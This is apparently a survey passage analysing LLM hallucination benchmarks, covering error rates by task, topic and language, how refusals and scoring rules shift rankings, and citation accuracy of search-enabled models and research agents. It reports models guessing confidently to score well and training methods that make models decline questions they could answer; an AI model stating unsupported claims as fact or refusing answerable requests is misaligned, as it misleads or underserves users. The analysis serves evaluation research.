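Coverage cannot easily explain some of the results in *GhostCite* (2026). DeepSeek's rate of invented citations ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science topics. In hardware architecture, the rate was 8.6% for DeepSeek and 99.2% for Grok 4, though both models were presumably trained on much of the same public literature. Grok 4 also invented all its citations in artificial intelligence, one of the best-documented fields, mostly by combining parts of example papers in the prompt.

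### Tasks

A model's rank on biographies is only a rough guide to its rank on other tasks. Song and colleagues compared their rankings of 16 models on six tasks with Kendall's τ, which, without ties, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The first comparison, between each task and the average of all six, gave correlations of 0.83 for biographies, 0.82 for everyday questions from Explain Like I'm Five, 0.78 for LongFact, 0.73 for both history questions and book continuations, and 0.56 for chatbot conversations. These figures are somewhat inflated because each task makes up a sixth of the average.

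Song and colleagues conclude that a good score on biographies does not necessarily mean a good score on long question answering. In their published scores for biographies and everyday questions, 100 of the 120 possible pairs of models are in the same order on both tasks, 18 are in the opposite order and 2 are tied, for a τ of 0.69. However, these are F1 scores, and a model that writes long answers gains recall on both tasks. On precision alone, only 89 pairs are in the same order and τ falls to 0.48.

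The second version of Mistral-7B, for example, had a precision of 63.9% on everyday questions, about the same as GPT-4's 63.7%, but on biographies it had 29.6% and GPT-4 had 52.2%. Everyday questions hardly separated the better models, since 13 of the 16 models had a precision between 58% and 70%. Each of these figures comes from only 50 answers, so chance could account for much of the difference in ranking.

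The way the judge works may also narrow the gap. In samples of 200, claims from answers to everyday questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies, and a longer claim has more parts that the evidence must confirm. For example, GPT-4o claimed that extra locomotives along a long train help spread the pulling force. A search result described the same practice but called the locomotives "DPUs" (distributed power units), and the judge marked the claim as unsupported. Strong and weak models both lose points this way.

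Model rankings on biographies and chatbot conversations agree even less, with a τ of 0.39 on F1. Mistral-7B came first on the conversations, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but 11 of the 16 models were within about six points of each other. Answers with nothing to check, such as poems, get an F1 of zero, so some prompts may have lowered every model's score by the same amount.

Tasks differ in how much there is to check as well. Multiplying the number of checkable claims per sentence in GPT-4's answers by the share without support gives a rough idea of how many unsupported claims a reader meets:

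| Task | Checkable claims per sentence | GPT-4's precision | Unsupported claims per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book continuations | 2.31 | 64.6% | 0.82 |
| LongFact | 2.24 | 84.3% | 0.35 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | 52.2% | 0.99 |
| History questions | 1.90 | 47.8% | 0.99 |
| Everyday questions | 1.71 | 63.7% | 0.62 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.92 | 51.5% | 0.45 |

GPT-4 had almost the same precision on biographies and chatbot conversations, but its biographies had about twice as many unsupported claims per sentence. The last column is only an estimate, because Song and colleagues measured density and precision using different sets of answers and different splitting programs.

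### Law, research, medicine and programming

HalluHard shows a much wider spread between areas, even for models from late 2025. These are its error rates for four models without web search:

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming (whole answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
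| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |

The programming column counts whole answers rather than claims, so it is not comparable with the others. If claims fail independently, Opus 4.5's failure rate of 44.8% per legal claim means that about 95% of legal answers with five checked claims would contain at least one failure. Under the same assumption, if a typical programming answer had ten packages, imports and calls in total, a failure rate of 25.7% per answer would mean that Opus 4.5 invented about 2.9% of them. Programming therefore looks far easier than law for Opus 4.5 when both are measured in the same unit.

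Among the three areas scored by claim, law had the lowest error rate for all 15 models and settings without web search. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Many of the legal questions concern established rules, such as whether a witness may testify about a defendant's travel plans, while Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. With web search, however, Opus 4.5 had a higher error rate on law (33.0%) than on research or medicine (both just under 30%).

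Fan and colleagues also looked for differences between areas using 350 short questions. The geography, history and science questions were about extremely obscure or invented facts, and the arts and research questions were about little-known or invented works. Error rates did not seem to depend on the area, as one would expect if area is mostly a proxy for rarity. But there were only 50 questions of each type, so the margin of error could be as much as 14 points, and short questions may not predict errors in long answers.

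Comparing programming languages is a better test in one respect, because the task type and scoring stay the same. Python, which has a very large amount of public code, had the lowest error rate in 15 of 17 model settings. DeepSeek-Chat failed on 48.7% of Python answers, 60.0% of R answers, 80.0% of Scala answers and 82.7% of Elixir answers. Opus 4.5's failure rates ranged only from 20.0% to 30.0%. With 150 answers per language, chance could explain differences of a few points, but not a gap as large as DeepSeek-Chat's.

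### Three historical topics

The topic-focused runs in *LLMPEDIA* limited the models to Ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement or Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia. Each model wrote about each topic under three sets of instructions: neutral, left-leaning and conservative. The table averages results across the three sets of instructions and covers only subjects with a Wikipedia page.

| Model | Verdict | Ancient Babylon | US civil rights | Dutch colonization |
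|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Unverifiable | 18.8% | 10.9% | 23.1% |
| | Refuted | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Unverifiable | 24.6% | 17.4% | 24.8% |
| | Refuted | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Unverifiable | 28.4% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| | Refuted | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Unverifiable claims were most common on Dutch colonization for all three models, which the paper attributes to weaker Wikipedia coverage of a topic outside the English-speaking world. For DeepSeek, however, the difference from Babylon was negligible. The share of its Babylon claims that were unverifiable ranged from 20.0% under conservative instructions to 33.5% under neutral ones, so a gap of a few points between topics may just reflect which articles the checkers sampled.

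The shares of refuted claims do not follow the same order. GPT-5-mini's was highest on civil rights, where the evidence was sufficient to confirm or refute the most claims. This is consistent with false claims on thinly covered topics often being labeled unverifiable. It does not show whether the model was less accurate on Dutch colonization.

### Languages

Studies disagree about whether models make more errors in languages with less text online. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) tested six families of open models on long answers in 30 languages and found no clear relation between a language's presence online and its error rate after adjusting for length. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found higher rates in languages with fewer resources, especially Icelandic. Up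 to 60% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one hallucination. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so the share of answers with an error can rank languages differently from a length-adjusted rate. Thoresen and Smart relied on detection programs trained on artificial errors, which may work less well in Icelandic than in English.

### Kinds of claim

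Min and colleagues sorted 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported in biographies by PerplexityAI, the search-based system in their study.

| Kind | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong date, number, name or other word | 10 | The fighter Glover Teixeira became a US citizen in 2023 (Wikipedia: 2020) |
| Another conflict with a single sentence | 3 | A film called successful was a commercial failure |
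| An error found only by reading the whole page | 7 | Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which her page does not mention |
| Subjective | 5 | A journalist's praise of Chadwick Boseman, copied as fact |
| Irrelevant to the person | 1 | A remark that little information about the person exists |
| Inconsistency within Wikipedia | 1 | One film award or several |
| Annotator's mistake | 3 | The supporting sentence was on another page |

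Of the 30 claims, a third had wrong words and 23% had errors that could be identified only by reading the whole page. The sample is too small to give precise shares. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 19% to 51% for wrong words and from 12% to 41% for whole-page errors, so either kind could be more common. The mix may not apply to other systems, because PerplexityAI often copied subjective sentences from Wikipedia, which a closed-book model cannot do directly.

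A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim in 13 of the 30 cases. Song and colleagues found contradictions for only 9 of 144 unsupported claims across a wider range of tasks. Much of the difference probably comes from the biographies, since a person's page lists dates, titles and prizes that can directly contradict a wrong answer.

Sorting errors does not show which kinds of claim are riskiest, because common kinds of claim will produce many errors even if models usually get them right. If a share *c* of all claims are dates, a share *s* of all errors are wrong dates, and the overall error rate is *e*, then

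error rate on dates = e × s / c

Suppose 10% of all claims are wrong and 30% of the errors are wrong dates. If dates make up 30% of all claims, then 10% of dates are wrong, the same rate as for other claims. If dates make up only 10% of all claims, then 30% of dates are wrong.

*FactNet* (2026) avoids this by fixing the number of questions of each kind. It sampled 2,000 facts, 500 each about dates and periods, relations, quantities and places, and asked models a separate question about each fact. GPT-4o answered 34.2% of the English questions about dates wrongly and declined to answer 2.4%. Dates and relations had the highest error rates. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused related things or people, 28% gave the wrong date, such as a date of death for a date of birth, and 24% gave a wrong value. These shares partly reflect the equal split between kinds of question. Direct questions may also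 overstate error rates for long answers, where a model can leave out a date it would get wrong.

The mix of errors also varies by subject. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) sorted the errors in Arabic answers from Fanar-1-9B, a single small model. Overall, 58.9% of the marked passages contradicted known facts, 27.4% did not fit the context and 11.1% were fabrications. Contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science and 79.8% in history, while geography had the largest share of fabrications, at 28.7%. Sources rarely contradict invented details, so a benchmark could report a higher share of refuted claims in science than in geography even if the model were wrong equally often in both.

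## Declining to answer

Claude 3 Haiku had higher factual precision than GPT-4o in the WildHallucinations tests, at 93.4% against 92.3%. But these scores leave out refusals, and Haiku responded to only 73% of the prompts, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. On the 5,891 subjects that all five leading models described, GPT-4o scored higher, with 95.1% against Haiku's 93.7%.

### How refusals change a ranking

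Suppose a model's precision is 95% on 75 well-known subjects and 80% on 25 obscure ones. If it answers every prompt, its average precision is 91.3%. If it declines to answer about 20 of the obscure subjects, its average on the remaining 80 rises to 94.1%, even though its precision within each group is the same.

The figures from Zhao and colleagues allow an estimate of how hard the declined subjects were. If a model answers N prompts with precision P, including N₁ shared subjects with precision P₁, then

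precision on the other subjects = (NP − N₁P₁) / (N − N₁)

GPT-4o answered about 7,560 prompts, which implies a precision of about 83% on the 1,670 subjects that at least one of the other four models declined. The same calculation gives 73% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 trailed Haiku by 4.6 points overall but tied with it on the shared subjects.

If Haiku had answered as many prompts as GPT-4o, it would have needed a precision of about 89% on the extra subjects to match GPT-4o's overall score. It probably would have fallen short, since GPT-4o's precision was only 83% on a similar set.

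Haiku's published response rate of 72.59% implies 5,747 answers, fewer than the 5,891 subjects that every model supposedly answered. This discrepancy is unlikely to explain the reversal, which comes almost entirely from GPT-4o's score. Removing the subjects that other models declined raises GPT-4o's precision by 2.8 points and Haiku's by 0.3.

Some readers may still prefer a model that declines more. Multiplying response rate, claims per answer and precision gives about 1,840 supported and 130 unsupported claims per 100 prompts for Haiku, and about 2,355 supported and 195 unsupported for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore produces roughly eight more supported claims for each additional unsupported one. Whether the extra supported claims are worth the extra errors depends on how much harm a wrong claim does.

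### Refusing, leaving out and hedging

A model that is unsure of a detail can decline the whole request, leave the detail out, or state it with a hedge such as "possibly". In the invented biography of Ilona Berzsek, six of eight claims had support, and the year of her Kossuth Prize was wrong. Her scores under each option would be:

| What the model does | Factual precision | F1 with K = 26 |
|---|---|---|
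| States that she won the prize in 1952 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Leaves the prize out | 86% | 0.36 |
| Says she won it, "possibly in 1952" | Depends on the splitter | Depends on the splitter |
| Declines to write the biography | Not counted | 0 |

If the splitter drops the word "possibly" when it breaks an answer into claims, the judge checks the claim without the hedge and fails it. LLMpedia instructs its splitter to skip hedged statements, so hedging a claim would have the same effect on the score as leaving it out.

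Benchmarks also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. Zhao and colleagues used a program that looks for set phrases and treats any reply containing "provide more" as a refusal. A paragraph full of claims would therefore be left out of the average if it ended by asking the user to provide more context.

Answers with nothing to check can affect scores even more. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) gave such answers a precision of zero. One of the models answered mostly in single words and scored 10.1% on a set of general factual requests. It would have scored 78.1% if answers with nothing to check had been excluded.

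### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common ways of testing models encourage them to guess. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, especially for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.
2. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
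3. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none.
4. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that always guesses ranks above an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.
5. Guessing therefore survives later training, and a few benchmarks that penalise hallucinations cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

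The claim about gaps rests on a theorem about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model sorts them by labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

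error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it should be small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must therefore write many wrong dates. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

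The arithmetic about guessing is simple, but its influence on developers is an empirical question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, reports that the vast majority of popular benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. This finding establishes the incentive, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from it.

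A post accompanying the 2025 paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), illustrates the incentive with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L* per 100 questions and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L*, so GPT-5-thinking-mini is ahead once *L* exceeds 0.04. With a penalty of one point, they score −4 and −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

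The comparison doesn't test whether accuracy scores cause guessing, since the two models differ in other ways. It also counts slightly against a strong version of the argument, because OpenAI released a newer model that declined half the questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer, *L* points, in the prompt. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. In their 2026 paper, they tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree.

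Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty for errors, the method improved every model's score at all three penalties. It also helped when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, though that version chose the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

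### What carries over to long answers

The theorem applies to long answers, but it treats a text with any falsehood as one error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one. The 2026 paper deliberately excludes answers that contain several vague claims.

A long-form benchmark's scoring method determines whether it rewards guessing. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, *s* of them supported, and the model could add another with probability *p* of being supported.

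| Score | When the extra claim raises the expected score | Effect of declining the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | *p* is above the answer's current precision | Left out of the average |
| F1, with fewer than K supported claims | *p* is above half the current F1 | Zero |
| F1, with K or more supported claims | *p* is above the answer's current precision | Zero |
| Answer-level score | Never | Zero |

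The rule for F1 follows from its formula, which simplifies to 2*s*/(*n* + K) when *s* is below K. Adding the claim therefore raises the expected F1 if *p* is greater than *s*/(*n* + K). Berzsek's biography has an F1 of 0.35 with K at 26, so adding a detail with an 18% chance of being right would raise its expected F1. To raise its expected factual precision, the detail would need a chance above 75%.

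The answer-level score is most like the accuracy scores that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because any answer with a chance of being fully supported has a higher expected score than a refusal. Once a model answers, however, it scores best by writing as little as possible. Factual precision can also discourage useful details. If an answer's precision is 95%, adding a detail that is 90% likely to be right lowers the expected score.

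In a long answer, a model can also leave out a fact it is unsure of, and the reader may not notice. It can omit a birthday from a biography, for example, but if it is asked only for the birthday, it must give a date or decline. The incentive to guess is therefore weaker in many long answers, although a model trained mainly on short tests could still guess in them.

### Invented and little-known subjects

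Using 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that how often a model declines to answer does not simply rise as its knowledge falls. Some of the questions compared invented artworks and research papers with real but little-known ones, using the same wording for both. The real artworks were by lesser-known artists who had exhibited in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations.

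Models declined more often when the work did not exist than when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title is absent from the training data, while a little-known work may appear there enough for the model to recognise it but not enough to answer. A guess then has some chance of being right. *HalluLens* reported a similar pattern. OpenAI makes a related point that a model with no ability in Māori can simply decline a question in that language, but a model with a little ability has to judge whether it can answer.

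The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how familiar the models were with each work, and the invented titles may have looked odd in some other way. The lower refusal rate for real works is weak evidence by itself, because a model that can answer correctly need not decline. The wrong answers are better evidence, though the groups were small.

Researchers could also test this idea by counting how often each subject is mentioned in OLMo-2's public training text. If partial familiarity encourages guessing, errors should be most common for subjects with a few mentions, and refusals for those with none. FActScore and WildHallucinations cannot test this well because they include only subjects with at least one usable page of evidence. Many of their rare subjects probably have a few mentions, which is where Fan and colleagues would expect the most guessing.

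### Hedging in long answers

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model hedges in the right places, which most long-form benchmarks do not. Its prompts, about 4,000 in total, cover people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. Each prompt lists the details to include, such as a film's director, release date and awards, and the database Wikidata provides the correct answers. The benchmark also has more than 20,000 short questions that cover the same details separately.

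To find out what a model knew, the researchers asked it each short question five times. If it never answered correctly, they counted the fact as unknown to that model. They then asked for the long answer and told the model to express uncertainty about any detail it was unsure of. They measured factual accuracy as the share of confidently stated details that were correct, so hedged details did not count.

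All ten models rarely hedged on facts unknown to them, with rates from 0.8% for Llama-3-70B to 6.0% for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated 96.1% of the facts known to it but hedged on only 1.0% of the unknown ones. Eight of the ten models hedged on more unknown facts when asked the questions separately, but none hedged on more than 5.4%. Fan and colleagues also found far more refusals on short questions than in long answers, though their two sets of questions differed.

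Models often seemed to hedge on the wrong facts. Only 13.8% of GPT-4's hedges in long answers were on unknown facts. But this figure may overstate the problem, because a fact counts as known if the model gets it right even once in five attempts. A fact that the model has a 20% chance of getting right each time has a 67% chance of counting as known, though hedging on it would still be sensible. The low rate of hedging on unknown facts is therefore stronger evidence of poor hedging than the 13.8% figure.

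Yang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on answers with appropriate hedges, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on long answers raised the share of unknown facts it hedged from 1.1% to 40.7%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. A mixture of short and long examples worked better. Combining the published rates gives the approximate results for every 100 requested details:

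| | Before training | Trained on long answers | Trained on short and long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated correctly | 57 | 38 | 45 |
| Stated wrongly | 42 | 36 | 32 |
| Hedged | 1 | 26 | 23 |

Training on long answers alone removed about 19 correct details and 6 wrong ones. Training on the mixture removed about 13 correct details and 10 wrong ones. If a hedge is worth nothing to the reader, the mixture is an improvement only if a wrong detail does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For long answers alone, the threshold is 3.4 times. A hedge may still have some value, though, for example if it helps the reader decide what to look up.

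Hedging in short answers did not carry over well to long ones. After training on short questions alone, the model hedged on 38.6% of unknown facts in short answers but only 13.4% in long ones. But training on long answers raised hedging on short questions to 71.3%.

### Training models to say only what they know

Training a model to decline can make it answer less without making it more accurate. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three such models on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. Two had been trained with Trust-Align, which lowered the smaller model's answer accuracy from 49.1% to 22.7% and the larger one's from 57.9% to 24.5%. On the questions they attempted, both were about as accurate as before. Much of the loss came from declining questions that other models answered correctly.

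Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried to remove doubtful details instead of whole answers. Their method, calibration-aware generation, is for models that write out reasoning before they answer. They used VeriScore to check each reasoning step and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then edited the final answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps. They trained the original model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the edited answer on its own.

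In a check of 1,000 edited answers, the editing had raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. The trained models also did better on VeriScore's F1, here averaged over five long-form benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Method that declines whole prompts | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
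| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Declining whole prompts scores poorly partly because a refusal gets an F1 of zero, however little the model knows. The labels seem to influence what the trained models write. Answers became shorter when Luo and colleagues changed reliable labels to unreliable ones, and longer when they did the reverse.

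Training shortened answers from the three Qwen models by 56% to 63%, including the effect of a further round for the two smaller models. Luo and colleagues say the method keeps answers informative, but F1 does not measure the loss of supported claims beyond K. If K is 20, an answer with 60 claims, 40 of them supported, has an F1 of 0.80. If training cuts it to 25 claims, 21 of them supported, F1 rises to 0.91, but the reader loses 19 supported details.

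Some of the discarded details are probably true. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its verdicts may therefore learn to leave out true details that are hard to confirm with a web search.

Amatya and colleagues also compared five earlier methods for training models to be more factual, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They applied each method separately to Llama-3.1-8B and had each resulting model write biographies of people from FActScore's list.

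| Training method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

FAITH had the highest precision but averaged less than one supported claim per biography. Its training used short reference answers from question sets, which encouraged one-word replies. FactGRPO had the only other significant gain in the long-form tests, with its F1 on biographies rising 1.7 points after the researchers removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

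On SimpleQA, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%. But the share of questions it declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%. Reporting only accuracy on attempted questions would have made this look like an improvement in knowledge.

These results do not rule out gains from longer training or larger models. Amatya and colleagues trained each version once, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. They did not test calibration-aware generation. Luo and colleagues report that their method raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on biographies from 48.2 to 61.1. Amatya and colleagues measured 37.0 for the untrained model. The gap between the two starting scores is almost as large as the reported gain, partly because Luo and colleagues had first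 taught Llama to write out its reasoning. An independent test would need to start from the same model, use the same K and judge, and report how many supported details each answer loses.

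## Web search and longer reasoning

Web search removes most invented sources from a model's answers. It is less effective against claims that cite real sources that don't support them, and how much it helps with these varies a lot between models. Longer reasoning before an answer has a smaller and less consistent effect, and it lowers accuracy in some tests.

### Early systems with search

A system that found the right Wikipedia page and copied from it would score close to 100% on FActScore. In 2023, PerplexityAI, which used search, scored 71.5%, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT, which did not. Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI's precision still fell by half from the most common people to the rarest, while ChatGPT's fell by four fifths.

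Earlier studies of short questions had found that a subject's rarity hardly mattered once a model could search. One good passage can answer a short question, but PerplexityAI's biographies contained 41 claims on average, and a few search results about an obscure person may not cover that many. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, since they appeared in 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones.

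The 2024 WildHallucinations tests included four systems with search, Cohere's Command R and Command R+ and Perplexity's Sonar-Small and Sonar-Large. Zhao and colleagues found that these systems did better on rare names than closed-book models. But Command R and Command R+ scored lower on subjects without a Wikipedia page than on subjects with one. Some of that gap may come from the judge, which would reject a true detail if the system had found it on a page outside the researchers' saved set.

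With search switched off, three of the systems produced fewer answers in which every claim was supported, but Sonar-Large produced more. Sonar-Large also had slightly lower precision than its base model, Llama-3-70B, at 85.2% against 87.0%. Llama declined 12% of the prompts and Sonar-Large only 2%, so Sonar-Large probably answered prompts about harder subjects. It also made more claims per answer, about 35 supported and 6 unsupported, compared with 26 and 4 for Llama.

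In the audit of flagged claims from the two Command R models, only 4% arose because the search had returned the wrong text. In 44%, the model had the right text but departed from it. For example, one model wrote that the games library libGDX was created in 2009. According to the page it had retrieved, libGDX's creator started a framework called AFX that year.

### Invented sources and misused ones

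HalluHard counts invented sources (reference failures) separately from misused ones (content failures). On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that web search cut reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

These two rates overlap. The judge's instructions treat the content as failed whenever the source does not exist, so an invented paper counts under both headings. Subtracting reference failures from the total failure rate leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it does not support:

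| Share of claims | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source invented or wrongly described | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Real source, claim not supported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| Passed both checks | 24.7% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 70.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited real sources in place of invented ones. The share of all its claims that misused a real source hardly changed, even though it cited many more real sources. Among claims that cited a real source, the share that misused it fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

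A content failure can be close to correct, as the SimpleQA error described earlier shows. The model cited the right paper and wrote that SimpleQA gathers challenging factual questions on diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. Only "time-sensitive" is wrong, but a claim fails if any part of it is wrong. A splitter like FActScore's might have produced four claims, three of them supported. Someone who knew only the paper's title and had a general idea of such tests could easily make the same mistake.

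Fan and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the whole pattern. Paper titles appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text. A search result gives a model the title and link it needs for a correct reference, but the model has to read the paper to get the content right. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. In programming, too, models called non-existent functions more often than they imported or installed non-existent packages. Package names are easier to come across than the details of how packages work.

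The kind of source probably explains much of the difference in failure rate between the two models. Claude Opus cited far more encyclopedia pages, while GPT more often cited research papers. A model can open and read a whole encyclopedia page, so Opus's lower failure rate may be partly due to easier sources. The judge may also widen the gap, because it sees only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text for each claim and could miss a detail deep inside a long paper. A fairer comparison would give both models the same papers in full.

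Some content failures are also open to dispute. In one answer, a model cited Carol Dweck's 2006 book for the advice that teachers should ask guiding questions instead of solving problems for students, and added two sample questions for a physics lesson. The judge failed the claim because the book does not contain those questions, but the human annotators accepted it as a fair application of Dweck's ideas.

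Outside research questions, the benefit of search was uneven:

| Area | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Programming (whole answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

The two small increases could be due to chance, but search clearly did little for GPT-5.2 on law. One reason may be that the prompt asks for exact page references, and the judge fails a citation if it cannot confirm every volume, page and year. For example, it rejected a real appeals court opinion because it could not confirm page numbers that a human reviewer found to be correct.

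### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches, reads the pages it finds and writes a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the main difficulty for these agents is reconciling and organising sources, rather than finding isolated facts. Other studies from 2026 support this, finding that agents mostly cite real, relevant pages but often report their contents inaccurately.

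*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, though some of these pages may have existed without being archived. By this measure, 10.7% of links from two research agents were invented, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search.

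The combined figure for the agents is misleading because nearly three quarters of their links came from Google's agent. That agent invented 13.3% of its links, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search invented 4.8%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than any of the company's four search models (5.4% to 8.8%). Google's agent also cited more links per report (113, about 15 of them invented) than OpenAI's (41, one or two of them invented).

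Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests links and let them correct their citations before finishing. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links. The much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

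A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research and write reports with citations. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on this last measure and GPT-5.2 scored 58.8%. The two models ranked in the same order on HalluHard.

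They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that two models could make. These are the shares of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

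Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes it harder for models to combine facts accurately. The decline is large, but the scoring may exaggerate it. Their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and the judge checks each claim against one source at a time. If a sentence combines findings from two papers, each paper supports only half of it, so it fails both checks. A model that reads more pages will probably write more sentences like that. The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% are also uncertain, because they could come from as few as 14 claims (11 of 14) and five claims (four of five).

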